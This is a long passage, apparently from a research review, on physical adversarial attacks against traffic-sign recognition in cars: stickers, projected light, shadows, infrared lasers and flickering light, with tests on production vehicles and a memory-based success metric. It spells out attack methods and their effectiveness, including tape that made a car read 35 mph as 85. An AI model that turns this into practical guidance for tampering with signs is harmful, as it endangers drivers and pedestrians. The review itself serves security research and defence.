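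The point about usefulness is fair, but the experiment is weaker as evidence about detectors in general, because the stickers had been computed against LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Running them on YOLO tests whether they transfer to a very different model, and gives little evidence about patterns computed for YOLO itself. The placement of the box also can't be the whole explanation, because the stickers kept much of their effect under semi-random crops. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, and they called finding one an important technical challenge.

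Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, used frames from 12 videos to optimise patterns that covered a whole stop sign and were meant to fool the detector Faster R-CNN. When they digitally inserted three of these patterns into video frames, the detector found the sign in 12 of 260 frames, although it had found the unaltered sign in all 260.

Printing the patterns removed most of the effect. Faster R-CNN detected signs with the two milder patterns about as often as a real sign standing nearby (121 of 185 frames against 109 of 187, and 86 of 201 against 77 of 159). Only the most extreme pattern made a clear difference, with detections in 78 of 209 frames against 151 of 205 for the real sign. The real sign was smaller, so the comparison probably understates the patterns' effect. Restricting the change to a small region, as a sticker would, worked only occasionally,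 and mostly on distant signs.

Lu and colleagues took the need for such large changes as a sign that a detector's box-finding step is a kind of natural defence. They also suspected that small and large perturbations work in different ways. Small ones might rely on many tiny numerical effects adding up, as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, while the network might recognise large ones as a different pattern. Simple image smoothing defeated the small perturbations but hardly affected the large ones. Lu and colleagues did not test this hypothesis further. If it is right, the explanation for the panda picture may not apply to the stop sign.

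### The detector attacks of 2018

The sticker group was also working on object detectors. A short demonstration, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), describes a video in which YOLO v2 detects the altered stop sign only when the camera is close to it, probably too late for a car to brake. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published the full method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018).

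YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, because one confident box is enough for a detection. The new loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and the optimisation tries to lower this probability below the detection threshold.

In early attempts, the patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the image, which confirmed part of the October criticism. Eykholt and colleagues then placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, so that the average also covered the sign's position. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Without the new penalty, the patterns were pixelated and stopped working at a distance, much like the fine-grained ones in the A4 experiment.

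They computed the patterns on YOLO v2 and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the patterns transferred. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector failed to report a stop sign.

| Detector | Setting | Poster over the whole sign | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
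| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These rates count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. The version of Faster R-CNN they used reports only objects with a confidence score of at least 80 per cent, which makes a miss more likely. The recordings began 30 feet from the sign, a distance a car covers in about 0.7 seconds at 30 miles per hour. The videos therefore leave out the earlier part of the approach, when a car would have to detect the sign to stop in time.

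Stickers on a wall or cupboard can make YOLO v2 report stop signs that aren't there. This appearing attack was less successful, working in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video, when the camera was within 10 feet.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (*ShapeShifter*, 2018) ran the more convincing road test. They applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, lowering the average loss over all the regions the detector proposes. They changed only the red part of the sign so that the white lettering stayed readable. They designed one pattern to be labeled "person", another "sports ball", and a third anything other than a stop sign. In a parking lot, they set each printed sign beside a real one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 miles per hour.

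Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame of all three videos, but it found the altered ones in only one frame out of 1,217. It usually reported nothing in their place, but it reported a person in 190 of the 405 frames of the first video and a sports ball in roughly 36 per cent of the second. Because the real sign stood next to the altered one, neither bad light nor ordinary detector error can explain the difference. This is the clearest result in the exchange, and it shows that neither a moving viewpoint nor a detector's architecture is enough protection against an attacker who knows the model.

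The patterns were conspicuous enough that Chen and colleagues expected people to notice something odd about the signs, but not to misread them. Fainter versions were much less effective indoors. The "person" pattern hid the sign or changed its label in 93 per cent of photographs at full strength and 13 per cent when fainter.

The patterns also transferred poorly to other detectors. The researchers showed the indoor photographs to seven other detectors trained on the same data. Six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted pattern, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" pattern worked better, and three of the seven detectors found the sign in four photographs or fewer. An attacker who didn't know which detector a car used could not have relied on any of these signs.

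### What the exchange left open

The detectors in these experiments were general-purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, points out that they were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which the only road-sign class is the stop sign. The attacks could make a detector miss a stop sign or label it a sports ball, but the experiments could not show whether a detector trained to distinguish dozens of signs would mistake one for another, the error that made the 2017 experiment alarming.

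Eykholt and colleagues also left open whether their attack would work against a complete driving system, which includes processing before and after the detector. They expected such a system to rely on the majority of frames, and their attack fooled YOLO v2 in most frames of their videos. But a hiding attack would be much harder against the sign memory in some production cars than against a majority vote.

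Another objection is that attackers have little reason to use stickers. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), the sticker attack takes a lot of effort and expertise, while a vandal could simply put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even without an attack.

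This is a strong objection to hiding attacks, because a car that copes safely with a missing stop sign should also cope with one it fails to detect. It is weaker when the camera misreads a sign or detects one that does not exist, because the car then has false information to act on and no missing sign to make it cautious. Secrecy also matters, because any passer-by can see a bag over a sign and report it, while a sign with what looks like graffiti may stay up for months.

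Two papers from late 2025 address the problems of conspicuousness and transfer. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confines the change to the edges of the sign and generates it with a network that has learned natural-looking textures. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues noticed that in poor light or from far away a camera can see only a sign's large features, such as its shape and general colour, and guessed that an attack for those conditions would need to alter the outline. *The Outline of Deception* reports white-box success on four sign-recognition architectures, strong transfer among them, and physical tests with printed samples from various distances and angles. Success with architectures designed for road signs partly answers the complaint about general-purpose detectors, but transfer among research models is still an easier test than transfer to a system whose design only the manufacturer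 knows.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, a method for producing images that look to a person like a logo or street art but that a recognition system classifies as a particular traffic sign. Such an image could be on a T-shirt or the back of a van rather than on a real sign, and nobody would think of it as a tampered sign. The objection that an attacker could just put a bag over a sign doesn't apply here, because covering or removing a real sign cannot make a car detect a new one. The attack is computed with full access to a model, but the paper also claims high transfer to two commercial sign-recognition systems in cars from leading brands. The comparable claim in 2018 was that an appearing attack worked on one known detector, from within 10 feet, in between a quarter and four-fifths of the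 frames.

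## Attacks with light and shadow instead of stickers

A sticker affects every car that passes and stays on the sign as evidence. An attacker who changes the light on the sign doesn't have to touch it and can stop at any moment. Researchers can also use light attacks to test whether classifiers are fooled only by printed patterns.

Some of these attacks change how the sign looks to everyone. The camera records the scene accurately, and the classifier makes the error. Others put a pattern into the image that nobody at the roadside can see, because the camera responds to light differently from the eye. Those attacks depend on the camera's hardware as well as the classifier, so a different camera may stop them.

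### Projected light

In *SLAP* (2020), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues used an office projector to cast a coloured pattern onto a real stop sign so that a neural network would no longer detect it.

A printer can cover red paint with black or white, but a projector only adds light, so most patterns on the red area come out as shades of red. To account for this, the researchers projected a small set of colours onto the sign and photographed the results. They then trained a small network, P, to predict the colour a camera would record for a given surface and projection. With x for the sign and w for the projected image, the attack is:

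minimise over w: average over i of J(Tᵢ(P(x, w))) + λ‖P(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w)

J is the target network's score for "stop sign", and Tᵢ places the lit sign in a road scene at varying distances, angles and brightness levels. The last two terms penalise large changes and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the sticker attacks, but P replaces the non-printability score.

They tested the two sign classifiers from the sticker experiment and two general-purpose detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN (a successor to Faster R-CNN). The indoor videos covered distances from 1 to 12 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees. The table gives the share of frames in which each network failed to recognise a stop sign when shown a pattern computed for that network.

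| Ambient light on the sign | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 100% | 48.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 57.5% | 7.2% |

Lux measures the light that falls on a surface. Lovisotto and colleagues give about 400 lux for a clear sunrise or sunset and about 18,000 for a sunny day. The paper's headline success rate of 99 per cent therefore applies at dusk, at dawn or in very dark weather, and the attack would almost certainly fail at noon.

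In a road test shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, the researchers drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres per hour. Both classifiers failed in every frame between about 18 and 7 metres, and the detectors failed in more than 77 per cent. A car that remembers a sign after recognising it in a single frame might still have displayed it. The projector stood about 2 metres from the sign. The researchers calculated that stronger projectors could work from 7.5 to 13 metres away, which is still close enough for passers-by to notice.

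In dim light, patterns computed for either detector also hid the sign from Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested. At 600 lux, they did so in only 17 to 24 per cent of frames. The detector patterns never fooled GTSRB-CNN, even in dim light, so transfer depended heavily on the target.

The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day but cause misreadings at night, when the car's own headlights shine on them.

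### An ordinary shadow

Drivers read signs with shadows on them every day. A camera records a shadow much as a person sees it, so if a shadow changes the label, the error comes from the classifier. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for triangular shadows that cause this error.

In 400 photographs, real shadows reduced lightness to an average of 43 per cent of its value outside the shadow, but changed the colour components little. The attack therefore simulates a shadow by multiplying the lightness inside a triangle by 0.43. The attacker chooses only the six coordinates of the triangle's corners. The search uses no gradients. It tries a population of triangles, records the classifier's confidence in the correct label for each, and moves the population towards the best ones found so far.

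The simulated shadows fooled networks of the same two designs as in 2017 on 98.2 per cent of the LISA test images and 90.5 per cent of the German ones. Paler shadows, which left 70 per cent of the lightness, succeeded on 73 and 67 per cent respectively. Successful searches took about 91 queries on average for LISA-CNN and 127 for GTSRB-CNN, which suggests that harmful shadows are not very rare and that a tree could presumably cast one by accident. But Zhong and colleagues removed dark and already shaded signs from the test images, so their figures don't measure how often natural shadows cause errors.

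The physical evidence is thinner. Outdoors, the researchers shaded a 25 mph sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed one approach. The classifier misread all 220 frames, 95.9 per cent of them as "Speed Limit 35". The researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the test did not involve a detector. In four indoor videos lit by a torch, the classifier misread 95 to 100 per cent of frames, but its most common wrong label accounted for only 71 to 93 per cent.

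The attack needs a single strong light source, and the attacker cannot choose in advance which wrong label the classifier will give. Because the sun moves, the errors are also temporary. In a simulation with eight German speed-limit signs, the shadow of a fixed object caused errors for between a few dozen seconds and several minutes. Extra sunlight can also cause errors. Gupta and Passerone cite an experiment by Hsiao and colleagues in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier labeled it as 80 km/h.

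Training on images with randomly placed shadows reduced the attack's success from 98 to 59 per cent on LISA-CNN and from 90 to 74 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit was much larger than Goodfellow and colleagues got from training on random pixel noise, probably because a shadow is defined by only six coordinates and a darkness, so random shadows sometimes come close to the one most likely to fool the classifier.

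### Infrared light that only the camera records

Camera sensors respond to some infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some vehicles use unfiltered cameras to detect more in the dark. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser at road signs. An unfiltered camera records the reflection as a purple, magenta or orange spot, while the driver sees an unaltered sign.

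The indoor tests, with the camera and sign stationary, covered four models on stop signs and four on speed-limit signs. Spots with an optimised position, size and brightness made every model miss or misread the sign in every trial. Randomly placed spots had no effect on three of the stop-sign models and fooled the fourth in 20 per cent of trials. With speed-limit signs, random spots succeeded in 10 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the model, so optimisation gave no improvement against at least one model.

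Sato and colleagues also filmed signs from a car moving at up to 13 kilometres per hour, starting 12 metres away. Across day and night tests, the classifiers misread the sign in at least 80.5 per cent of frames. For speed-limit signs at night, however, the wrong label matched their simulation's prediction in no more than 31 per cent of frames.

This attack only has to hit a stationary sign, whereas earlier infrared attacks had to aim at a moving camera. It worked with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign and failed completely beyond that. Moving the camera sideways weakened the attack more than changing its distance from the sign, because the reflection looks different from another angle. YOLOv3 was hard to fool on stop signs. An attack prepared for a camera 6 metres away worked at that distance but failed at 4, 5 and 7 metres. The daytime tests took place at about 980 lux, and the researchers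 doubted that the attack would work in strong sunshine without a more hazardous laser.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that, unlike the 2024 one, aims for a label chosen in advance. It reports average success rates above 90 per cent at almost all the camera positions tested, including some that represent different places in a lane. Success fell at some positions 1.5 metres to the side, where reflections of the light source were more prominent. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) replaces the fixed spot with a fast-spinning infrared display whose pattern an attacker can change or trigger on demand.

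All three attacks require a camera that records infrared. Manufacturers seldom publish such details, so it is uncertain how many cars have one. Sato and colleagues believed that the Tesla Model 3 had one, and *The Spectrum Strikes Back* notes that some driver-assistance systems already use infrared-sensitive cameras at night.

### Flickering light and row-by-row exposure

Many car cameras have a rolling shutter, which means that the sensor exposes the rows of an image one after another. If a lamp flickers fast enough, different rows record it at different brightnesses. A person sees steady light, but the image has stripes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used this effect in an attack they call GhostStripe. For each colour, the value of the pixel in column u and row v is:

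I(u, v) = A(u, v) + B(u, v) · g(v)

A is the image under ambient light alone, and B is what the lamp would add at full brightness. The last factor, g(v), is the lamp's average brightness, from 0 to 1, during the exposure of row v. The attacker controls only g, so every perturbation consists of horizontal stripes. As the car approaches, the sign moves and grows in the image, so the system has to keep adjusting the flicker to keep the same stripes on it.

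Guo and colleagues tested the attack by day, under partly cloudy skies, using a real stop sign and a car moving at about 10 kilometres per hour. The YOLO detector found the sign as accurately as before, but the classifier, which they trained on German signs, misclassified it in 81.5 per cent of frames on average, or 73.4 per cent with a black-box version of the attack. A targeted version made the classifier label the sign "priority road" in 83.2 per cent of frames. The 94 and 97 per cent figures in the paper's summary of results come from the best runs.

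The rolling shutter lets coloured stripes into the image, but random stripes caused almost no errors, so the attack succeeds only because the classifier is sensitive to particular ones. A yield sign, with its distinctive triangular shape, was harder to attack. In a stationary test, the untargeted white-box attack succeeded in 54.8 per cent of frames and the black-box one in none.

A longer exposure blurs the stripes because it averages g over more of the flicker. In the camera Guo and colleagues tested, each row starts its exposure 30 millionths of a second after the one above. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second therefore spans the delay across about 33 rows, and one of 1/250 spans the delay across about 133. In the lab, the targeted attack failed completely at 1/250 of a second, but they argue that car cameras need exposures shorter than 1/500 to avoid motion blur.

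Strong ambient light overpowers the lamp, but a camera may use a longer exposure in dim light, so darkness doesn't always help the attacker. Distance also weakens the stripes. The targeted attack produced the chosen label in 46.7 per cent of frames when the sign first came into view, compared with more than 80 per cent within 25 metres. The system can attack only one car at a time and requires knowledge of that car's camera. The targeted version also needs a sensor attached to the car.

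### Which remedies fit which attack

An infrared filter would block the laser reflection, but also the infrared light that helps the camera at night. Sato and colleagues therefore tried to detect the grainy texture that laser light leaves in an image. In a small trial, their method caught 96 per cent of attacked images by day and 92 per cent at night. It also raised a false alarm on 6.7 per cent of clean night images, often enough to be a nuisance on a real road.

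A manufacturer could defend against flicker by using a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, or by randomising the order of the rows. Both add cost. The attack would usually not affect a second camera with different specifications, but some driving systems use the second camera only as a backup.

Adding a filter and a global shutter to the camera blocks one way of altering the image but doesn't change the classifier. The camera still records shadows and visible projections just as well. Defending against those attacks requires changing the classifier or using another source of information, such as a map.

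Adversarial training helped against the projector. Lovisotto and colleagues retrained both sign classifiers on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. At 120 lux, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 20 per cent on GTSRB-CNN and to 0.1 per cent on LISA-CNN, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by less than half a percentage point. But these projections were computed for the original networks. New ones computed for the retrained networks would probably succeed more often, but Lovisotto and colleagues did not test any.

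Defences designed for stickers may not work on road signs. PatchCleanser covers different parts of an image and certifies the label if the classifier's output stays the same. Hiding one digit can change the meaning of a speed-limit sign, whereas a dog is still recognisable with one ear hidden. In tests that included simulated infrared attacks and clean signs, Sato and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified a wrong label in about a third of cases on average.

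How much a misread frame matters also depends on the rest of the car. Guo and colleagues wanted to test whether their stripes would change how a simulated car drove, but the public driving systems they knew of responded to traffic lights and not to signs recognized in camera images.

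## Tests on cars on sale

An attacker testing a car on sale sees only a symbol on the dashboard and, in some cars, a change of speed, whereas a research model gives a score for every frame. Manufacturers don't publish their networks, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. By 2022 three groups had tried this, each on a single car or camera system.

### One system at a time

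In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on German speed-limit signs and used it as their surrogate. They averaged the loss over random changes of view and brightness, much as the sticker attacks did. They also penalised colour in the pattern because speed signs are mostly black on white, and the resulting patterns look like ordinary wear or sun damage.

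The researchers expected fewer than 5 per cent of their patterns to fool a car, too few to justify printing hundreds of full-size signs. They therefore showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in more than 90 per cent of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. The researchers chose some of these by hand, printed them and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert. They then drove a car past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign recognition.

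About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The printed signs were the best of 1,500 candidates, so the figure does not show how often a typical pattern transfers. It also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues scored two odd reactions. The system sometimes froze for about a minute, which they counted as a success although they could not tell why it froze. They counted a lack of reaction to the sign as a failure, reasoning that ignoring an adversarial sign is a valid way to deal with it. In a test of hiding attacks, the same lack of reaction would have been a success.

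The security company McAfee published the best-known test on a car in February 2020. Its researchers had designed stickers to fool a webcam-based classifier, and found that these also made the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera in 2016 Tesla cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They then removed stickers to find out how few were enough, and found that a single piece of black tape about two inches long, which extended the middle of the 3, produced the same error. Anyone could copy this final version with black tape, without computing gradients.

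Some of these Teslas let the driver set the cruise control to the speed limit the car had read, so the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both models had sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee the driver braked well before the car reached 85. The acceleration seemed to require an early version of the cruise control and a double tap on its lever.

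*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's reply that the altered sign could also fool a person, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not for autonomous driving. If people also read 85, the sign is not an adversarial example. McAfee says many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but gives no figures for what they read. A driver who doesn't notice the tape could still read 35 or 85. Most people would probably still read a 3 with a longer middle bar as a 3 at close range, but this is less certain from a moving car.

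McAfee also tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. It did not appear to work, though McAfee called this testing very limited. Tesla told the researchers it would not fix the problem in the older hardware, according to MIT Technology Review.

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) attacked a newer car, a 2021 model that recognises only speed-limit signs. They computed their patterns on the YOLO v5 detector, and their simulated viewing conditions included blur and low resolution to imitate a camera in a moving vehicle. They filmed a 40 km/h sign from a car and ran YOLO v5 on the video. Their hiding attack succeeded in 96 per cent of 824 frames, and their untargeted attack in 90 per cent of 525.

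Both attacks also worked on the production car, which failed to display the 40 km/h limit after passing the sign. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers tried each attack on the car only once, as they confirmed to Wang and colleagues. The researchers also reported only that the correct limit was missing. Displaying no limit doesn't help the driver, but it is less dangerous than displaying a wrong one.

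### Three published attacks on four cars

These tests showed that someone could fool a particular production system, but not whether the same attack would work on other cars. Wang and colleagues tested this with the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the 2018 detector attack by Eykholt and colleagues, the attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* by Zhao and colleagues (2019), and the attack by Jia and colleagues.

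None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. In the original white-box settings, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent in the papers. Errors in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

Wang and colleagues tested four cars but listed five models, to keep the manufacturers anonymous: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. They computed each of the three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate.

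The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They repeated every combination three times. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car did not display the sign before passing it, and an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the car did not display the limit as it passed. All five functions displayed the clean sign in every run.

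| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Surrogate model | Successful runs, Car 2's stop-sign function | Successful runs, the other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | YOLO v5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
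| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, an average success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Part of that gap arises because the papers averaged over video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign.

Transfer rates between research models also poorly predicted which attacks would fool a car. The attack by Jia and colleagues had by far the highest published rate but failed in all 30 of its runs. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest, but its Faster R-CNN version hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time.

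The most worrying result came from Car 2. Both successful patterns kept the sign off its display for the whole slow approach, three times out of three, although the attackers knew nothing about its network. Wang and colleagues could not find out why the car was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that a long development cycle may have left it with an older type of model. The same car read the attacked speed-limit signs correctly, so the weakness was limited to one function.

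Three runs per test give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. An attack that works on half of all approaches has one chance in eight of failing three times in a row, so some attacks that scored zero may still work some of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that three runs of every test already took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed too much over a longer session. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The true share is probably smaller, because that figure counts all sales of the five possible brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that each brand uses much the same system in all its models.

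All the tests took place in bright sun, so they don't rule out attacks that work at dusk. The tests also used off-the-shelf attacks. An attacker who could buy the target car and try hundreds of patterns on it might do better, as the screening by Morgulis and colleagues suggests.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why attacks that fooled detectors so rarely fooled cars. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. The longest wait was 60 seconds, so the cars may retain a sign for longer than that.

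They call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds. These cars stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that point. The design suits the task because a speed limit applies from the sign onwards and a lorry may block the camera's view of it at the last moment.

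Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a single detection is enough to store it. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance has to work at all ten:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The car misses the sign on only 35 per cent of approaches. Now suppose that an appearing attack works just 10 per cent of the time at each chance. It fails only if it fails at all ten, so its overall success rate is:

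1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The hiding attack is nine times as effective as the appearing attack in individual frames, but the appearing attack succeeds almost twice as often over a car's whole approach.

The calculation assumes that the ten chances are independent, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same image, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. If all ten chances had the same outcome, the success rates would go back to 90 and 10 per cent. On a real approach, the rates should fall between these and the calculated ones.

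Wang and colleagues turned the same idea into a metric that researchers can calculate without a car. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each one, hᵢ for a hiding attack and aᵢ for an appearing attack. The success rates for the whole approach are then:

hiding: product over i of hᵢ^(m/n)

appearing: 1 − product over i of (1 − aᵢ)^(m/n)

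with m = d/(v·t)

Here d is the distance at which the detector normally starts to detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. The number of chances, m, is the duration of the approach divided by t. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so it has ten chances if t is about 0.22 seconds.

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows t, and the experiments show only that one second is enough. If t were a full second, the car in the example would have just over two chances, and the hiding attack would succeed on about 79 per cent of approaches instead of 35. Wang and colleagues therefore average their results over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

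The formula also suggests that the rooftop tests were unusually hard for hiding attacks. At 5 mph, the same 30 metres would give the car about 60 chances to detect the sign, and an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding it each time would keep it hidden throughout only about 0.2 per cent of approaches. Only an attack that works almost without interruption can succeed at that speed, which fits the results, in which every combination either always worked or always failed. At normal road speeds, some of the 28 failures might have been partial successes.

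Wang and colleagues then applied the metric to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks on stop signs. The white-box columns give results for the detector that each original paper attacked, and the transfer columns give averages over six other detectors.

| Hiding attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, estimate for the whole approach | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, estimate for the whole approach |
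|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in at least 99.9 per cent of frames from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10 per cent between 5 and 10 metres. Averaging the rates across distances obscures the low close-range rate, whereas multiplying them gives a result dominated by it. This is probably also why the attack does better over the whole approach against other detectors than against the one it was computed for, since its success rates against them are lower on average but more even across distances.

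The transfer estimates of 11 to 14.5 per cent are much closer to the 6.67 per cent measured on real cars than the original papers' 51.6 per cent is. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that memory may be a major reason for the attacks' poor results. But in their own car tests, the only car without this kind of memory resisted every attack, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. With four cars this could be chance, but memory clearly can't be the whole explanation. Some of the patterns may never have fooled the cars' detectors, with or without memory.

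### False signs and wrong numbers

If the analysis of memory is right, false signs should be the more serious problem. Averaged over frames, Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack looks more effective than their appearing attack, both white-box and in transfer. But over the car's whole approach to the sign, the estimated white-box success rates are 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for appearing, and the transfer rates are 12.4 and 64.2 per cent. Memory also makes false signs harder to defend against, because the defence has to work every time during the approach, whereas a defence against hiding needs to work only once.

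Wang and colleagues did not show false signs to the four cars, so the best evidence on these comes from the DiffSign attack, which disguises a false sign as a logo or street art. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a success rate of 97 per cent on the production systems of two leading brands, with two types of sign in different positions. That is far higher than any average for hiding attacks on cars, and the difference is in the direction the memory analysis predicts. But DiffSign is newer and stronger than the three attacks in the 2024 tests, so memory may account for only part of the difference. The two papers also share two researchers, so an independent test on more cars would help.

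How memory affects attacks that change one sign into another depends on a design choice that outsiders can't see. For example, a car may read an altered speed-limit sign correctly from far away and wrongly from close up. The attack fails if the car keeps its first reading and succeeds if later readings replace it. Wang and colleagues left these attacks for a separate study. The tape on the 35 mph sign was an attack of this kind, so the low success rate they found for hiding attacks is not evidence that cars rarely mistake one sign for another.

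### From a wrong reading to an accident

A car can misread a sign without driving any differently. Morgulis, Jia, Wang and their colleagues measured what the car reported or displayed, and McAfee's test was the only one in which the error changed how a real car moved. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), Wang and others found in separate work that even attacks that make more than 70 per cent of detections fail can have no effect on a complete driving system, which also tracks objects, plans a route and controls the vehicle.

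A detector can also report a false sign without the car braking for it. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carry parts of a pattern that a detector classifies as a stop sign when they walk close together. In several tests the detector often reported stop signs but the car did not stop, and the paper leaves the reason for future work. DiffSign caused unnecessary emergency stops in every trial in a driving simulator, while the older attacks caused none. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces whether and how such errors spread from perception to planning and control. An attack's success rate against a detector is therefore weak evidence about accidents unless the researchers also tested the software that acts on the detections.

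Reports of the tests on production cars mention no crash on a public road traced to an adversarial sign. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since the researchers were not investigating accidents. Such a crash might also be hard to recognise. An investigator would need to know what the sign looked like at the time and what the car had read, and an attacker could remove a piece of tape within seconds. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, told Beene in 2020 that real attacks were improbable until cars became truly autonomous. Beene adds that cars with driver assistance still need an attentive driver, who should be able to see that 85 is the wrong speed for the road.

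Maps are the most obvious safeguard, because a car that knows the limit is 35 could reject a reading of 85. When Mobileye replied to McAfee, it relied partly on the argument that future autonomous cars would have this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found little evidence of it in current products. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, the manuals and websites mentioned only the camera. Maps also did not affect the rooftop results, because no map could have included signs that the researchers had put up for the afternoon.

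A map may not include the temporary signs put up for roadworks and accidents, so a car that always followed its map would ignore limits that protect people working on the road. If it always followed its camera instead, it would accept a false sign. A sensible compromise might be to treat camera readings far above the mapped limit as doubtful and accept lower ones. This would prevent the 85 mph error, but a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway could still make the car brake in front of fast traffic.

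Other sensors help more with locating signs than with reading them. Radar measures distance and speed but cannot read a printed number. It could help a car detect that a supposed stop sign is moving with the van in front. This check would work against false signs on vehicles or clothing, but not against tape on a real sign.

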